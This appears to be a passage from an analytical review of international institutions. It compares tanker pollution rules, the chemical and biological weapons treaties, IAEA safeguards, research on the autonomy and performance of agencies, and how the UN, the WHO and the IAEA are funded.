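The difference lies in what it takes to catch and punish a violator. Enforcing the limit of 60 litres per mile requires an aircraft to find a slick, link it to a ship and measure it. The coastal state then has to send the evidence to the country where the ship is registered (the flag state), which alone can prosecute. Duruigbo lists reasons flag states often do nothing: the ship may never visit their ports, the oil lands on someone else's beaches, and some shipowners are more powerful than the governments that register their ships. The limit for a whole voyage looks easier to enforce, because a tanker that arrives to load with clean tanks has almost certainly dumped its oil. But the inspection has to take place in the exporting country, which has little to gain from it.

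An inspector in any port can see whether a tanker has segregated tanks. If it does not, the port state can detain the ship without waiting for the flag state, and each day of detention costs the owner money. Most violations are stopped before that point. Mitchell stresses that the equipment rules prevented violations rather than merely deterring them, and that they relied on existing arrangements. Before a tanker can sail, a shipyard must build it, a private classification society must certify it and an insurer must cover it. A captain who wanted to dump oil needed only his crew's cooperation, but an owner who wanted to leave out the tanks would have needed the cooperation of all three.

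Later evidence shows that installing equipment is not enough where the crew has to keep it working. Crist (2003), in *Cost Savings Stemming from Non-Compliance with International Environmental Regulations*, reported that nearly half of the ships inspected in port broke at least one rule on storing or disposing of oil. The figure includes minor faults and covers all kinds of ship, so it is weak evidence about ballast tanks. Crist thought that most owners tried to comply and that 10 to 15 percent of the fleet persistently did not. Some of these owners saved money by neglecting the machinery that treats oily waste, then saved more by dumping the waste when the machinery failed. In Crist's examples, dumping saved a ship between $50,000 and nearly $400,000 a year. Segregated tanks are harder to cheat with because they are part of the hull.

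#### The American threat behind the equipment rules

Mitchell argues that the design must explain the difference in compliance, since the two sets of rules bound the same countries over the same years and both gave companies strong reasons to cheat. Most studies compare cases that are much less closely matched. But states' attitudes to the two sets of rules differed. Most shipping states opposed the equipment rules and, by Mitchell's account, accepted them largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more.

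Mitchell (1993), in *Intentional Oil Pollution*, describes how leadership on the issue had passed from Britain to the United States, which cared far more about it and had far more power to influence others. The Americans also had more than fifteen years of failed discharge limits to learn from. A sceptic could say that owners fitted the tanks because the United States wanted them to and might otherwise have closed its ports to their ships.

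American power probably explains why the equipment rules exist better than it explains why they worked. If the United States had pushed as hard for the discharge limits, it would still have had to find out which ships were dumping oil in mid-ocean. Mitchell (1994), in *Heterogeneities at Two Levels*, adds that the successful rules took advantage of differences between states. The equipment rules let governments that wanted clean seas and had busy ports act on their own, so they no longer needed the cooperation of indifferent flag states.

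The tanker study is therefore strong evidence that design matters when a great power wants the rule to succeed and the violators are private companies. It does not test what happens when the violator is a great power, and a government, unlike a tanker, cannot be detained in port.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The treaties on chemical and biological weapons have nearly the same members, and each bans a whole class of weapon. Only one has inspectors.

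| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | 1972 | 1993 |
| Permanent staff | A handful of officials in Geneva | About 500, at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague |
| Declarations | A yearly exchange of information that many members skip | Compulsory, covering stockpiles and relevant factories |
| Inspections | None | Routine visits, and short-notice visits if another member asks |
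| If a member suspects cheating | It may complain to the Security Council | It may demand an inspection |

The Soviet Union was one of the biological treaty's three sponsors, along with Britain and the United States. After signing, it secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than sixty people, Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The United States accused Moscow of breaking the treaty, but the treaty gave inspectors no right to visit. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992.

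OPCW inspectors, by contrast, watched the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, the entire stock that members had declared. The United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023. The chemical treaty also lets members request inspections on demand, which go ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member executive council vote within twelve hours to stop them. As with negative consensus at the WTO, the suspected state, rather than its accuser, has to find allies.

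No member has ever used that rule, so it is weak evidence of good design. Governments may fear a retaliatory request or an inspection that finds nothing. Inspections of declared stocks also don't find undeclared ones. The OPCW confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared arsenal. In March 2018, somebody poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury with a nerve agent that no member had declared. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it.

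Downs and colleagues' question about depth, whether a treaty makes states do more than they would have done without it, also applies to the record of destruction. A 1985 American law already required the army to destroy most of its chemical weapons, and in 1990 Washington and Moscow agreed to cut their stocks heavily. The treaty probably made destruction more complete and certainly made it more believable, but the two largest owners had already partly decided on it.

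#### The protocol that failed in 2001

In 1995, members of the biological treaty began negotiating a protocol to add a verification system. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a complete draft. It would have set up an organisation somewhat like the OPCW. Members would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, accepted visits to a random selection of them, and allowed investigations when another member suspected a violation.

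On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and said that no changes to the text could save it. The American delegation's main objections were that the protocol would not catch cheats and that it would expose American biodefence work and drug companies' trade secrets. It argued that a weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory, and that a violator could leave its weapons laboratory off the list or clean it before a visit. That December the United States tried to end the negotiators' mandate, and the members suspended their conference for a year.

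Together, the two reasons amount to the trade-off between detection and exposure in Coe and Vaynman's theory of arms control. If that trade-off was the real obstacle, no draft could have worked. But a government that wanted to avoid scrutiny would have given the same reasons. In September 2001, press reports revealed secret US biodefence projects that inspectors might have exposed, and that some experts thought came close to breaking the treaty.

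Other governments were also an obstacle. They had fought over export controls and how intrusive the visits should be, and some were probably relieved that the United States took the blame. Supporters of the International Criminal Court went ahead without American membership, and these governments could have done the same with the protocol but did not. Either they thought a protocol would be pointless without the country that had the largest biotechnology industry, or their own commitment was weak.

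The talks since then have produced little, and the treaty still has no inspectorate. Members have held regular meetings of experts since 2003 and created the small support office in 2006. In 2022 they set up a working group that could discuss verification again, but by the end of 2024 it had failed to reach consensus even on creating bodies to review new science and promote cooperation. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty, using artificial intelligence for verification.

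#### A poor match

The chemical and biological weapons treaties differed in almost everything besides the inspectorate, so the inspectorate may not explain their different results. A useful chemical arsenal requires tonnes of agent and large plants to make it. Living agents multiply, so a small stock can become a large one in weeks, and a violator can destroy the evidence as quickly. Mitchell makes a similar point about two environmental treaties. A limited number of factories made the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, while millions of people can trade in endangered species. That difference affected how easy the treaties were to enforce and which enforcement rules the states chose.

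The great powers also treated the two agreements differently. The United States supported the chemical treaty, whose negotiators had consulted the chemical industry closely, and opposed the biological protocol, which its drug industry distrusted. Negotiators finished the chemical treaty in 1992, when relations between the great powers were unusually friendly after the Cold War. The comparison is therefore best read as an example of endogenous design, in which the easier problem and the more willing powers produced the stronger rules. Inspectors in Sverdlovsk would have made the Soviet lie much harder to keep up, but the Soviet Union would almost certainly not have signed a treaty that let them in.

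### Nuclear safeguards before and after Iraq

The IAEA offers a rarer kind of comparison because its members changed the rules after an obvious failure. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections, known as safeguards. Originally, each state declared its nuclear material, and inspectors visited agreed points at its declared sites to check that none was missing. These inspections could show that a state's declarations were correct, but were much less able to show that they were complete.

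Iraq joined the treaty and passed its inspections for years. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. They found a large secret effort to enrich uranium for a bomb. Iraq had done some of the work at the Tuwaitha research centre, in buildings that IAEA inspectors had no routine right to enter, though they had been visiting the centre about twice a year. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing trucks loaded with enrichment equipment.

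The IAEA missed Iraq's programme only partly because its rules were weak. It could already request a "special inspection" at a site a state had not declared, but had never done so. The amount of declared material determined how often inspectors visited, so they spent much of their time in Canada, West Germany and Japan. This seems to fit Barnett and Finnemore's account of routines that displace their original purpose. The agency also had no intelligence service, and member governments did not give it the information that might have justified a special inspection. American intelligence had also badly underestimated the programme.

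#### What the Additional Protocol added

In 1992, the IAEA's governing board confirmed that the agency could carry out special inspections and use information from governments. Other changes needed new legal authority, which the board provided in May 1997 by approving a model agreement called the Additional Protocol.

A state that accepts the protocol has to declare its nuclear material and much else, including uranium mines, research on enrichment even where no uranium is involved, factories that make centrifuge parts, exports of sensitive equipment, and the use of every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' for a building on a site where they are already working. They can wipe surfaces and send the dust to a laboratory, where a few particles can reveal that somebody has enriched uranium nearby. The state may cover equipment or restrict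 routes to protect commercial secrets, provided the inspectors can still verify what they need to.

South Korea gives the clearest sign that the new rules matter. Before its protocol came into force in February 2004, it had resisted a request to visit a laser laboratory. That August, while preparing its first declaration under the protocol, it disclosed that scientists had used lasers to enrich a tiny amount of uranium in 2000. The government, the alliance with the United States and the laboratory were the same under both sets of rules, and the wider duty to declare exposed the experiment. Libya, by contrast, had only the old type of agreement, and its secret weapons programme came out in 2003 through Western intelligence and its own decision to confess.

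#### Why acceptance stayed voluntary

The board could approve a model text but could not impose it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges members to accept safeguards, and most take this to mean the older agreements they have already signed. A majority of members, including all five recognised nuclear powers and every member of the IAEA's board, would have to support an amendment to the treaty. It would then bind only the states that ratified it.

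Many governments also object on principle. The treaty's nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament, and states without weapons ask why they should accept more inspections while those powers keep their arsenals. Brazil has declined to sign partly for this reason and partly to protect its enrichment technology. Egypt points to Israel, which never joined the treaty. The voluntary approach has still brought the protocol into force in more than 140 states. But a state with something to hide can legally stay out, and the states that accept probably include most of those that would have behaved well anyway, so a simple comparison of treaty members with and without the protocol would exaggerate its effect.

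The years before and after 1997 differ in other ways. Laboratories became better at analysing dust, companies began selling detailed satellite photographs, and governments grew more willing to share intelligence with the agency. All of these would have improved detection under the old rules too. The South Korean case largely avoids this problem, but it concerns a cooperative government and a very small experiment.

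### Reporting to a council with vetoes

The IAEA's inspectors can find a violation but cannot punish it. They report to the Director General, who reports to the 35-member board. The board can find by majority vote that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, and no member has a veto. The agency's statute then requires the board to report the violation to the Security Council, where sanctions or force need nine of fifteen votes and no veto. In Gutner and Thompson's pyramid, the agency can succeed at the bottom by detecting and reporting a violation, even if nothing changes at the top.

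Referrals to the Security Council have failed in different ways. In 1993 China opposed sanctions on North Korea, in 2006 Iran refused the Council's demand to stop enriching uranium, and in 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions over Syria's chemical weapons.

In Iraq in 1991, the same agency had a united Council behind it. Inspectors had the right to go anywhere, and within a few years they had found and dismantled most of the nuclear programme. But Iraq had also just lost a war and faced a crippling trade embargo, so it could not refuse inspections for long. Few states under investigation will be as weak, and none of the permanent members is likely to be.

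A different voting rule could shift some of the power. The embargo on Iraq had no end date, so lifting it required a new resolution, which the United States or Britain could veto. France and Russia wanted to relax the embargo in the late 1990s but could not do so without their agreement. The design worked like the WTO's negative consensus, because the penalty continued until the states that favoured it agreed to stop. This design also weakened Iraq's reason to cooperate, since American officials suggested that the embargo would stay as long as Saddam Hussein remained in power. The Security Council could impose the embargo only because no permanent member had objected in 1990.

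Much as in Syria's civil war, abolishing the veto would do less than it seems to, because a great power that protects the target could ignore the sanctions and keep trading with it. Detecting a programme is still useful when the Council is deadlocked, because individual governments can impose their own sanctions and the fear of exposure may deter some states from starting one. Both effects depend on governments believing the inspectors.

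In March 2003 the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States, a permanent member of the Council, invaded with its allies less than two weeks later. American search teams eventually confirmed that the programme had ended in 1991. The inspectors had broader rights in Iraq than the Additional Protocol would have given them, and they had reached the right answer, but they could not make the United States wait for them to finish.

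## Statistical comparisons of performance

Researchers need ratings of many agencies on a single scale to learn how common each kind of failure is, because paired cases cannot show this. In 2017 Lall published the first dataset of this kind and concluded that agencies perform better when their staff are free of member states' control in practice, regardless of how much independence their charters grant.

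### Why states spoil their own agencies

Lall's theory rests on what economists call time inconsistency, where the plan that was best when it was made is no longer best when it has to be carried out. In the standard example, a government wants people to expect stable prices, but just before an election it would like to cut interest rates to create a short boom. The usual remedy is to let an independent central bank set the rates.

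States that create an agency face a similar temptation. Suppose ten states found an agency that is worth 5 to each of them if none interferes. Each can later bend the agency's work to help an ally or an exporter at home. A state that does this gains 8, but every member, itself included, loses 1, so it ends up 7 better off. If all ten interfere, each gains 8 and loses 10, and the agency is worth only 3 to each. Lall (2023), in *Making International Institutions Work*, treats this as a public-goods problem, in which each state gives little weight to benefits that go to the others.

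Lall expects formal autonomy to be a poor guide to actual autonomy, so making a secretariat independent on paper may not stop states from interfering. No court stops a state that pressures an agency in breach of its charter, and the state mainly risks its reputation and some of the benefits of a working agency. Founders try to give the staff enough freedom to do the job while keeping enough control to protect themselves, but they often misjudge the balance because they can't foresee which issues will matter to them. Changing the charter later usually takes a large majority, so states work around it.

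The theory also depends on staff using their freedom well, which Barnett and Finnemore doubt. Lall replies that officials who want a bigger budget are more likely to get it if donors think the agency works, and that many officials believe in its mission. The budget argument assumes that donors can tell whether an agency works. The World Bank's repeated failures in Lesotho suggest that this can take them a long time.

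### Measuring freedom and results

The performance ratings come from five governments that wanted to know which agencies deserved their aid money. Britain and Australia each rated 41 of the organisations in the dataset on six points, including results, cost control and transparency. The Netherlands rated 31, Sweden 23 and Denmark 17. Together the five governments covered 53 organisations, including a few public–private partnerships and non-governmental bodies in which states play a large part. Denmark gave each organisation a single score. For the other four governments, Lall combined the separate grades into one index that captures as much as possible of what those grades have in common.

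To measure actual autonomy, Lall surveyed the heads of all 53 organisations and examined their accounts. The index adds up six items, each worth between 0 and 1:

- whether the staff propose new policies
- whether they draft the budget
- whether they prepare the governing body's agenda
- how the governing body decides (1 for majority voting, 0.5 for a supermajority, 0 for unanimity)
- the share of contributions that comes from donors other than states
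- the share of income that the organisation earns itself, for example from fees or investments

The index of formal autonomy scores the same six items from the organisation's written rules. An imaginary agency would score 6 if its charter let staff propose policies, draft the budget and control the agenda, provided for majority voting, and permitted both private gifts and earnings. Suppose that in practice its staff propose policies and draft the budget, but states control the agenda and decide by consensus. If private donors supply a fifth of its contributions and it earns a tenth of its income, its actual score is 2.3.

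Across the 53 organisations, the correlation between formal and actual autonomy is 0.35, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in formal autonomy therefore account for roughly 12 percent (0.35 squared) of the differences in actual autonomy. Lall reports that the correlation is not statistically significant, which is puzzling because a correlation of this size among 53 cases would be significant by the usual test. The correlation is weak whether or not it is significant.

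The next table gives the main results as regression coefficients. Each coefficient estimates how much higher an organisation's rating is for each extra point of autonomy, comparing organisations of similar age, staff size and presence in the field.

| Rating | Organisations | Actual autonomy | Formal autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| British | 41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Australian | 41 | 1.21 | 0.17 |
| Dutch | 31 | 0.56 | −0.04 |
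| Swedish | 23 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Danish | 17 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Average of the five | 53 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The last row is the easiest to interpret because Lall put all the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 before averaging them. One extra point of actual autonomy is associated with a rating 0.11 higher. The other rows use different units, so their larger numbers do not mean larger effects.

The link between actual autonomy and performance is unlikely to be due to chance in five of the six rows. The exception is the Danish row, which has the fewest organisations. None of the coefficients for formal autonomy is statistically distinguishable from zero, and the margins of error are narrow enough to limit how large any effect is likely to be. On the British index, an extra point of formal autonomy probably adds no more than about 0.47, less than half the estimate for actual autonomy.

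### How two food agencies diverged

The FAO and the WFP have similar formal designs but very different performance ratings, and Lall used archives and interviews to find out why. Under the FAO's constitution, the director-general proposes action, drafts the budget and sets the agenda, and members can settle most questions by majority. But one senior official said that "the rules say one thing, but member states do something else". In practice, committees of government delegates make the important proposals, and members nearly always decide by consensus, even on some matters where the constitution requires a two-thirds vote.

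The big food exporters, above all the United States, supported the FAO at first but came to fear that helping hungry countries would cost them sales. They vetoed a 1946 staff plan for a World Food Board, which would have held an emergency reserve. In 1954 they persuaded the FAO's council to endorse guidelines against food aid that displaced commercial imports. Newly independent countries later joined and demanded more aid and more field programmes. From 1980, rich members responded by cutting, delaying or withholding their contributions, and sometimes by threatening to leave.

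The WFP's staff write its plans, its budget and nearly all the proposals that reach its board. During the Cold War they pushed through projects in Cuba, Ethiopia, Nicaragua and Vietnam that the United States, historically the largest donor, informally opposed. Lall notes that in most of these cases the United States chose not to block consensus because it expected to lose a vote.

This is a clear example of an agency getting results over a great power's objection, and a formal rule seems to have helped. The WFP's regulations require a majority vote if consensus fails, so an objection alone could not stop a project. The FAO had a similar rule, but its members let it lapse. The voting rule mattered in the WFP because members were willing to use it, which gives design a larger role than the regression results suggest.

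Lall attributes the WFP's freedom to its specialised work and its allies. Moving food across the world within days takes logistical expertise that few government delegates have. The WFP works with about 1,250 non-governmental organisations, and its partners together spent 82 times as much as it did, while the FAO's partners spent 7 times as much as the FAO. According to a WFP official, pressure from charities such as CARE and Save the Children helped change American policy on where the agency buys its food. The United States had long opposed buying food in or near the countries that needed it, because shipping food from donor countries gave American farmers an outlet for their surpluses.

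Funding sources explain less of the difference. Over the decade Lall examined, non-state donors provided 15 percent of the WFP's contributions and 12 percent of the FAO's, so both depended heavily on governments.

Comparing results is also somewhat unfair to the FAO. Lall points out that the number of undernourished people worldwide barely changed in forty years, while the number receiving WFP aid rose from 15 million in 1980 to an average of 97 million. In Gutner and Thompson's pyramid, the first figure belongs at the top and the second much nearer the bottom. The world's population also grew greatly over those decades, so a constant number of hungry people means a falling share. Administration took about a fifth of the FAO's spending and 7 percent of the WFP's, but the WFP's total includes millions of tonnes of food, which lowers its administrative share.

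### The later data and four health agencies

Lall's 2023 book extends the dataset to 54 institutions and to ratings published between 2008 and 2018. It also adds a sixth evaluator, a network of 18 donor governments called MOPAN. In this larger dataset, actual autonomy is associated with better ratings from all six evaluators, although the Danish result is only marginally significant. An increase of one standard deviation in actual autonomy is associated with a move from the middle of the performance ranking to about the 74th percentile, compared with only the 52nd for the same increase in formal autonomy.

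In these data the correlation between formal and actual autonomy is −0.05, or practically none. This divergence does not depend on the index's money items, which are scored differently for the two kinds of autonomy. An agency gets a full point for formal autonomy if it may accept private donations, but for actual autonomy it gets only the fraction of its funding that private donors supply. When Lall leaves out both items, the correlation is −0.19.

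States taking back power explains only part of the divergence. Almost half of the institutions have at least one governing body that is allowed to decide by majority vote but works by consensus, which fits the theory. But staff tend to have more control over proposals, budgets and agendas in practice than on paper, because charters often leave these tasks unassigned and the staff take them on.

The book also compares four health agencies based in Geneva: the WHO; UNAIDS, which coordinates the UN's work on HIV; Gavi, which pays for vaccines in poor countries; and the Global Fund, which finances programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. In the table, a rating of zero is about average.

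| | WHO | UNAIDS | Gavi | Global Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal autonomy | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Actual autonomy | 1.4 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Average performance rating | −0.5 | −0.6 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

The WHO's founders wanted an independent technical agency. Members of its Executive Board had to be health experts and served in a personal capacity, and staff swore not to take instructions from any government. In 1950, industrialised countries proposed turning the board into a body of government representatives. The first Director-General, Brock Chisholm, defeated the plan by threatening to resign. Even so, Lall finds that committees of the governing bodies soon took over most of the work of proposing policy, which the constitution had assigned to the board.

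Gavi and the Global Fund have few formal guarantees of independence, but their members include companies, campaigners and researchers as well as governments. The two organisations also choose which large health programmes to finance, and government delegates usually lack the information and training to question those choices. Lall counts both features as sources of actual autonomy.

Founders also design an agency's membership and purpose, but the index of formal autonomy measures neither. The health cases are therefore good evidence that rules on voting and staff powers do not guarantee independence, but much weaker evidence that founders can do nothing to secure it. The agencies also do different jobs. Gavi can count the children it has helped to vaccinate, whereas the WHO has to negotiate with governments and warn them about outbreaks they may prefer to play down.

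### Does freedom cause good performance?

States may give more freedom to agencies that already work well. The 2017 study is open to this objection because the heads answered the survey from September 2013 onwards, after the five governments had published their ratings. To address it, Lall predicted each agency's autonomy from how technical its work was, and found that agencies with higher predicted autonomy performed better. But this method works only if specialised staff improve performance solely by making agencies more autonomous, and doctors and engineers presumably also do some things better than generalists. Lall acknowledges that the data are not enough to settle this.

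The book finds that autonomy improves performance and that performance increases autonomy. The first effect is statistically clear in six of seven versions of the analysis, and the second in eight of twenty-one. Lall concludes that autonomy is the main driver. However, the second effect, though less certain, does not look smaller. A typical rise in autonomy takes an average institution to the 86th percentile of performance, while a typical rise in performance takes it to the 95th percentile of autonomy.

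An agency's task may also explain both its autonomy and its ratings. In the later data, institutions that allocate money tend to have more autonomy and better British ratings, while those that help states negotiate agreements tend to have less autonomy and worse ratings. The evaluations grew out of a campaign among donors for measurable results, and vaccinated children are easier to count than prevented disputes. Lall controls for an agency's subject area, such as health or education, but not for its task. The book's two-way analysis goes further and assumes that tasks such as allocating money affect ratings only through autonomy, which is hard to believe.

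The evaluators were also not fully independent of each other. Danish and Dutch officials used the British evaluation as a source, and most of the governments drew on MOPAN's surveys, so some agreement was inevitable. Lall argues that biased donors would favour the agencies they control, which would make the benefits of autonomy look smaller. This answers the charge of political favouritism well, but it does not address a shared preference for results that are easy to count.

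Even if the link is causal, autonomy leaves much unexplained. In the book's main analysis, autonomy and the other variables together account for about 36 percent of the variation in average ratings. A 2024 review of *Making International Institutions Work* notes that institutions with similar actual autonomy can perform very differently and that bureaucracies vary in their ambitions and routines. It questions whether "states mess things up while bureaucrats keep things running smoothly" is the whole story. Barnett and Finnemore's pathologies could therefore help explain why some autonomous agencies perform badly, though this would not be a case against autonomy itself.

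### Great powers and inspectors

Evidence that states interfere with agencies does not by itself show that great powers do. The autonomy index scores a veto available to every member the same whether Luxembourg or the United States is likely to use it, and it treats all government money alike. Lall found that the results did not change after allowing for how far the strongest member outweighed the rest. In the later data, the size of the largest member's economy relative to all the others combined had no consistent relationship with performance or autonomy.

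This does little to clear the great powers of blame. Most of these institutions have nearly every state as a member, so the largest member's relative size hardly varies (the ratio lies between 0.20 and 0.24 for the middle half of the observations), and a statistical test cannot detect its effect. The case studies are more informative. In the FAO's history, the United States was the main obstacle at first, but developing countries and other rich members later contributed to the deadlock.

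The sample is also a poor guide to arms control. More than three-quarters of the organisations in the 2017 study work in economic development, education, the environment, humanitarian aid or health. The book's full list omits the IAEA, the OPCW and the organisation that monitors for nuclear tests. Donors chose which institutions to evaluate mainly by how much aid they had given each one, and they don't fund inspectorates as aid.

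The closest substitute for nuclear inspectorates is the group of institutions, about a quarter of the total, that monitor whether states comply with agreed policies. They tend to have less actual autonomy, although the relationship is no longer statistically clear once Lall controls for other differences. Lall's explanation is that states can easily watch this kind of work. That seems doubtful for nuclear inspectors, who handle confidential information that most member governments never see. An inspectorate might therefore have more freedom than these results suggest, but it also depends on access that the inspected state can refuse.

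### Decisions as a measure of success

Sommerer and colleagues give formal design more credit, partly because they measure something else. They collected tens of thousands of decisions by governing bodies and calculated how fast each body's annual output grew. Growth rates let them compare organisations that make many decisions with those that make few. A body that goes from 10 decisions a year to 12 has increased its output by 20 percent, while one that goes from 500 to 510 has increased it by 2 percent, even though it added more decisions.

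The analysis covered three features of design: majority voting; delegation of powers to an independent body, such as a secretariat or court; and formal access for outsiders, such as companies, experts and campaign groups. Only majority voting raised output on its own, and the effect appeared in the long run. Access raised output where majority voting was more extensive, and delegation did so where outsiders had more access. The link between access and majority voting makes sense because outsiders can supply information and possible solutions, but under unanimity one state can block whatever they suggest.

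Sommerer and colleagues note that their concept of performance differs from Lall's, and the difference can change how an agency is judged. The WFP's board usually meets for an hour or two and approves almost everything the staff propose. The agency's success depends on trucks, warehouses and local partners, so a count of board decisions would be a poor measure of it. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, has extensive majority voting and good access for outsiders, a combination that favours output, yet it is among the five institutions with the lowest average ratings in Lall's book. A governing body may also make fewer decisions because it has already settled the main questions.

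The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Majority voting is one of six items in Lall's index of formal autonomy. If it helped and the other five did not, the index could still show no clear effect. Majority voting in practice also counts towards actual autonomy, which does predict good ratings.

The output study has its own problem with cause and effect. States may give up their vetoes when they already agree on most things, and a group that agrees will probably make more decisions under any rule. Measuring growth removes permanent differences in how much organisations decide, but not the effect of states coming to agree more over time.

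### Treaties with and without enforcement

Neither study directly tests whether an agency works better when it can punish a state for breaking the rules. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman et al., 2022) comes closer. It gathered 224 studies of what treaties had achieved and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while those on human rights, the environment, security and other subjects mostly did not. Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that seemed able to improve results.

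This is evidence that design matters, including a part of design that the autonomy index leaves out. An agency whose staff have little freedom might still do its job if states that break its rules lose money or trade. But the synthesis covers treaties, many of which have no agency of their own, and it has the same weaknesses as the studies it combines. Endogenous design is also a problem here, because governments are more likely to accept penalties where they expect to comply or where each wants to hold the others to a bargain, as in trade.

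Enforcement can also fail after states have agreed to it, as it did at the WTO after the United States blocked appointments to the Appellate Body until it had no members left.

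## Budget and lending records

Lall's index treats an agency's income mainly as a source of independence from governments. Income could also matter more directly, because an agency that cannot pay for its work will fail under any rules. Budget records show who stopped paying and when, but seldom why. Researchers therefore also need to ask whether the state could afford to pay, what it demanded in return, and whether the agency did better once the money came back.

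### How members set the dues

The UN General Assembly revises its scale of dues every three years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026), the formula is based on national income and other economic data. The United States owes 22 percent of the regular budget, which is the most the UN may charge any member, while China owes 20 percent and Japan 6.9 percent. The United States owes 26.15 percent of the separate peacekeeping budget and China 23.78 percent. The WHO adapts the UN's scale to its own membership, according to its *Assessed contributions*.

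The scale sets only each member's share of the budget. Members decide the budget's size separately, and since the 1980s the largest payers have often insisted on zero growth. Zero real growth lets the budget rise only with inflation, while zero nominal growth keeps it at the same number of dollars. At 3 percent annual inflation, a budget frozen at $100 million for 25 years would end up buying what $48 million bought at the start, even though no government had voted for a cut.

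In most UN bodies, every state has one vote on the budget, so a majority that pays very little can approve spending that a few rich members must finance. According to the Congressional Research Service, American policymakers have long complained that their country pays the most but has minimal influence over the process. In 1985, Congress threatened to cut American dues to 20 percent of the UN budget unless the UN weighted budget votes by contribution. The General Assembly did not adopt weighted voting, but the threat led it to agree a year later to settle budgets by consensus wherever possible, which gave the United States something close to a veto.

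### How donors' money overtook dues at the WHO

According to the WHO, dues supplied most of its funds for much of its history. Members then capped their dues. Health Policy Watch's *WHO Needs to Explore Incentives for Flexible Donations* reports that zero-growth policies kept dues at their mid-1990s level while voluntary contributions rose to 88 percent of the budget.

| Period | Dues as a share of WHO funds |
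|---|---|
| Much of its early history | More than half |
| 2020–21 | 16 percent of the approved budget |
| 2022–23 | 13 percent of financing |
| 2030–31 (target) | 50 percent of the core budget |

The WHO reports that in 2022–23, donors tied 87 percent of their voluntary contributions tightly to particular programmes and deadlines. If everything apart from dues was voluntary, donors had fixed the use of about three-quarters of the WHO's money before it arrived.

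According to WHO, one of its working groups found that earmarking money for particular programmes leaves "pockets of poverty" in a budget that looks healthy overall. For example, an agency might need $50 million for polio and $50 million for emergencies, but receive $80 million for polio and $20 million for emergencies. It would have all the money it asked for, but its emergency programme would still be $30 million short because it could not use the polio surplus to fill the gap.

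These donors gave the WHO far more than their dues required, so it would be odd to call them obstructive. But each wanted a say over its own money, and together they left the agency with little to spend on problems that no donor had chosen in advance, such as an outbreak of a new disease.

Members could have ended the freeze at any time. In January 2022, Björn Kümmel, the German diplomat leading the working group, said that governments understood the funding model was unsustainable but did not all agree to pay more, as Devex's *No consensus on WHO assessed contribution increase* reported. That May, members agreed to raise dues in steps to half of the core budget by 2030–31 at the latest, according to the WHO. In return they wanted reforms to how the WHO operates, and PAHO's *World Health Assembly agrees historic decision to sustainably finance WHO* describes a task group of members that would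 recommend improvements in transparency, efficiency and accountability.

WHO member states approved a second 20 percent increase in membership fees in 2025, while the United States was leaving. Health Policy Watch's *Nations Approve WHO Membership Fee Increase as US Exit Squeezes Budget* says the plan aims to make the WHO less dependent on the whims of major donors. Devex's *WHO secures 60% of base budget for the next two years* puts the gain at about $180 million over two years, only around 4 percent of a base budget of some $4.3 billion.

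The decision to raise dues suggests that neglect was a major reason for the long freeze. Members agreed to pay more after a pandemic had made the harm from a weak WHO obvious, and nothing else about their relations with it had changed as much. It is not yet clear whether more flexible funding improves the WHO's work. By the time of the 2026 Ebola epidemic, the WHO had higher dues but had also lost its largest government donor, so its response cannot show the effect of flexible funding alone.

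### Nuclear inspections on a flat budget

Member states held the IAEA's budget to roughly zero real growth from the mid-1980s until 2003. During those years the amount of nuclear material under safeguards grew severalfold, and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme gave inspectors more to look for. More recently, the regular budget for safeguards has been around €150 million a year for about 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, or about €115,000 each. This has to cover laboratories, cameras and analysts as well as visits.

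The IAEA's workload is an unreliable guide to how much money it needs, so these figures may make it look more underfunded than it is. Sealed containers and remote cameras can replace some visits, and a store of spent fuel that is ten times as large does not need ten times as much inspection. More money would also have done little to expose Iraq's secret nuclear program before 1991, because the IAEA would mostly have spent it on extra visits to declared sites in other countries.

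The shortage cannot clearly be blamed on a great power either. Rich members wanted to hold the total down, while developing countries resisted extra money for inspections unless the IAEA also spent more on helping them to use nuclear technology. The United States regularly gave voluntary money for safeguards on top of its dues, which leaves the inspectors dependent on one government's goodwill. The budget does not show this risk as long as the contributions continue.

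### The UN runs out of cash

The UN's regular budget pays for its headquarters, political missions and human rights work, among other things. It has run short repeatedly since 2019. Pew Research Center (2025) found that the UN had drawn on its reserves five times since July 2019 and borrowed a record $607 million from them in 2024. The United States paid nothing in 2025. It paid about $160 million in February 2026, when UN officials said it owed 95 percent of the regular budget's arrears, according to Arab News' *US pays about $160m of the nearly $4 billion it owes*.

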